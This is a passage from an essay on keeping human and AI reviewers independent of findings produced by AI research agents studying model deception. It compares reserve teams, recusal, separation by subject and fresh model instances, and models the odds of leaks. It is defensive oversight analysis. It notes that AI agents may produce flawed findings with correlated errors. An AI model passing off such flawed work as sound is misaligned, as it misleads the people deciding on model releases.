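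Education and reading are harder to separate. Knight and Leveson let the students use any reference books they liked, since programmers at separate companies might well use the same ones. Two teams of AI safety researchers will probably have read many of the same papers. Bowkis and colleagues list human reviewers' shared biases as one reason why errors in research results may be correlated. A company could add someone from another field, such as a psychologist who studies lying. She would know less about language models but might question a definition that everyone else takes for granted.

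The teams may also use the same AI model. If the unexposed team asks the model to suggest experiments, write the code and comment on the plan, the team may get much the same advice that the agents followed. It would then still be exposed to the system that produced the findings, even without seeing them. The Sedona Conference similarly says that AI tools can reduce contamination in clean rooms only if their developers did not train them on the protected information.

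### Could a fresh AI instance do the review?

A company can reset an AI reviewer, just like its research agents, by starting a new session without the old notes. This works because reading a report in ordinary use does not change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

The company could start a fresh instance for each of the 400 reports, so that no instance would know the other 399 results. Each could then work blind, unlike a reviewer who has already seen a batch of results. At the $4 per agent-hour that Chen and colleagues reported, an hour on each report would cost only about $1,600, excluding GPUs. Similarly, The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that *N* versions of a program used to cost about *N* times as much as one, but that language models have made programs much cheaper and people are now experimenting with many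 versions again.

A fresh instance of the model that produced the findings has no access to them, but it has the same weights, so it still has the tendencies that led to them. If the original agents defined deception only as lying, a fresh instance may well do the same.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents will tend to make the same errors because they share weights, architectures and training data. Agents trained with the same reward model, which scores their answers during training, also inherit its biases. This argument is based on how developers build these systems, not on measurements. If it is right, 400 fresh instances could all miss the same conceptual error.

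The correlation probably depends on the kind of mistake. Models' outputs vary from one run to the next, so a fresh instance has a reasonable chance of noticing a slip such as a wrong file name. It is much less likely to notice a false assumption that its training makes it accept every time.

A model from another developer would not share the agents' weights, though it probably learned from much of the same public text. A newer model from the same company could be less independent if its training data included the agents' reports, or documents by researchers who believed them. It would have been exposed to the findings even though it would not recall them. To check for this, the company would need a record of the model's training data as well as provenance records for its research files. It could instead use a model trained before the agents' work, but that model might not be good enough to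 review the research.

Fresh instances are most useful for finding errors that people can then confirm. For example, if one reports that the training data contains test questions, a researcher can check the data. The company learns much less when an instance reports that a study is sound, and that report is itself an unvetted finding.

### Leaks

A separate team has to stay separate until the company needs it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a member will learn something about the findings each time she has contact with an exposed colleague, through a meeting, a shared document or a conversation over lunch. If the contacts are independent, the chance that the team is still unexposed after 100 of them is

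0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Five people who each have one such contact per working day reach 100 contacts in four weeks. They would need to reduce the risk per contact to about 0.1% to have a 90% chance of remaining unexposed that long. At that risk, the chance would fall to 52% after six months, or about 650 contacts.

These figures are only illustrative, and not all exposure is equally serious. Someone who hears that "the deception work is going well" has learned much less than someone who has read 400 reports. But she has learned which way the results point, which she might also learn from routine business. If the company gives a project twice as many GPUs, everyone can guess that its results are promising. In *Allen*, a regulator's normal procedure exposed the witness.

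The company can reduce the separate team's contact with exposed colleagues by giving the team its own meetings, files and manager, and by sending necessary questions through a monitor. Members also need to be able to report a leak without getting into trouble. If one of the five reviewers overhears a result and says so, the company can replace her and keep the other four, who are still unexposed.

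### Choosing an arrangement

The table shows four ways to apply separation to the deception study, supposing that the safety team has 20 researchers.

| Arrangement | What the company does | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | Employs a second team of 20 that never sees the agents' findings | Twice as many staff | The teams may still share training, literature and AI models |
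| Reserve team | Keeps three of the 20 away from the agents' work on deception | Three people can't use the findings | They can't redo everything, and lose their independence once they learn the results |
| Separation by subject | Has ten follow the agents' work on deception and ten their work on sycophancy | Less shared knowledge | The agents' work on both subjects may have the same flaws |
| Recusal | Takes exposed researchers out of the decision after the withdrawal | Loses expertise when it is most needed | There may be nobody qualified left |

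Full separation gives the company a complete second attempt at the problem, but few companies would pay for it, and there may not be another 20 people with the right skills. The second team would also lack the agents' correct findings, so it would probably work more slowly. Full separation makes sense only for a decision that would be catastrophic to get wrong.

A reserve team is much cheaper, because its members can do other useful work until the company needs them. The chipmaker AMD had a similar fallback during its legal disputes with Intel over microcode. Slater reported in *Microprocessor Report* that AMD was selling 486DX processors that depended on its right to use Intel's microcode. Losing in court would have forced AMD to withdraw them, but it could still have sold its less profitable 486SX chips, which already used clean-room microcode. After an earlier ruling against it, AMD had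 faced a delay of about six months while it finished a clean-room version.

The company has to choose its reserve team before the agents report anything, because people who have seen the results can't serve on it. If the company later withdraws the 400 results, the team's three researchers can define deception, choose which methods to compare and design one decisive test, though they can't rerun all 400 experiments. They should report directly to whoever decides whether to release the model, because an exposed manager who summarised their work could reintroduce the old conclusion.

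Separating the team by subject keeps everyone working. If the company withdraws the deception results, the ten researchers who followed the sycophancy work can review them, and the other ten can review the sycophancy results if those are withdrawn. Each group will know less about the other's subject than their colleagues do, but more than an outsider would. But if the company loses confidence in the agents altogether, both groups will have been reading unreliable work, and they may have picked up the same habits from it, such as trusting a particular kind of benchmark. Choosing subjects that use different methods and different AI models would reduce this problem.

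Recusal requires no advance preparation, so a company that has made no other plans will probably rely on it. It works if only a few people have read the findings. If all 20 researchers have, the company has to recruit outsiders, use people who know much less, or let exposed researchers decide. Recusal also requires the company to know who was exposed, including people who only heard about the results.

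An exposed researcher who is recused can still explain how the code works, point out a bug or run an experiment that someone else designed. She shouldn't choose the measure of success, decide which methods to test or vote on the release. If she thinks the reserve team has made a mistake, she can object in writing after its members have recorded their verdict, and they can then check whether the objection holds without the withdrawn results.

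Most companies would probably get the most independence for their money by using a small reserve team for the release decision and separation by subject for everyday work. A company that can spare only one person should still keep her away from the findings and ask her to write the question that everyone else will have to answer.
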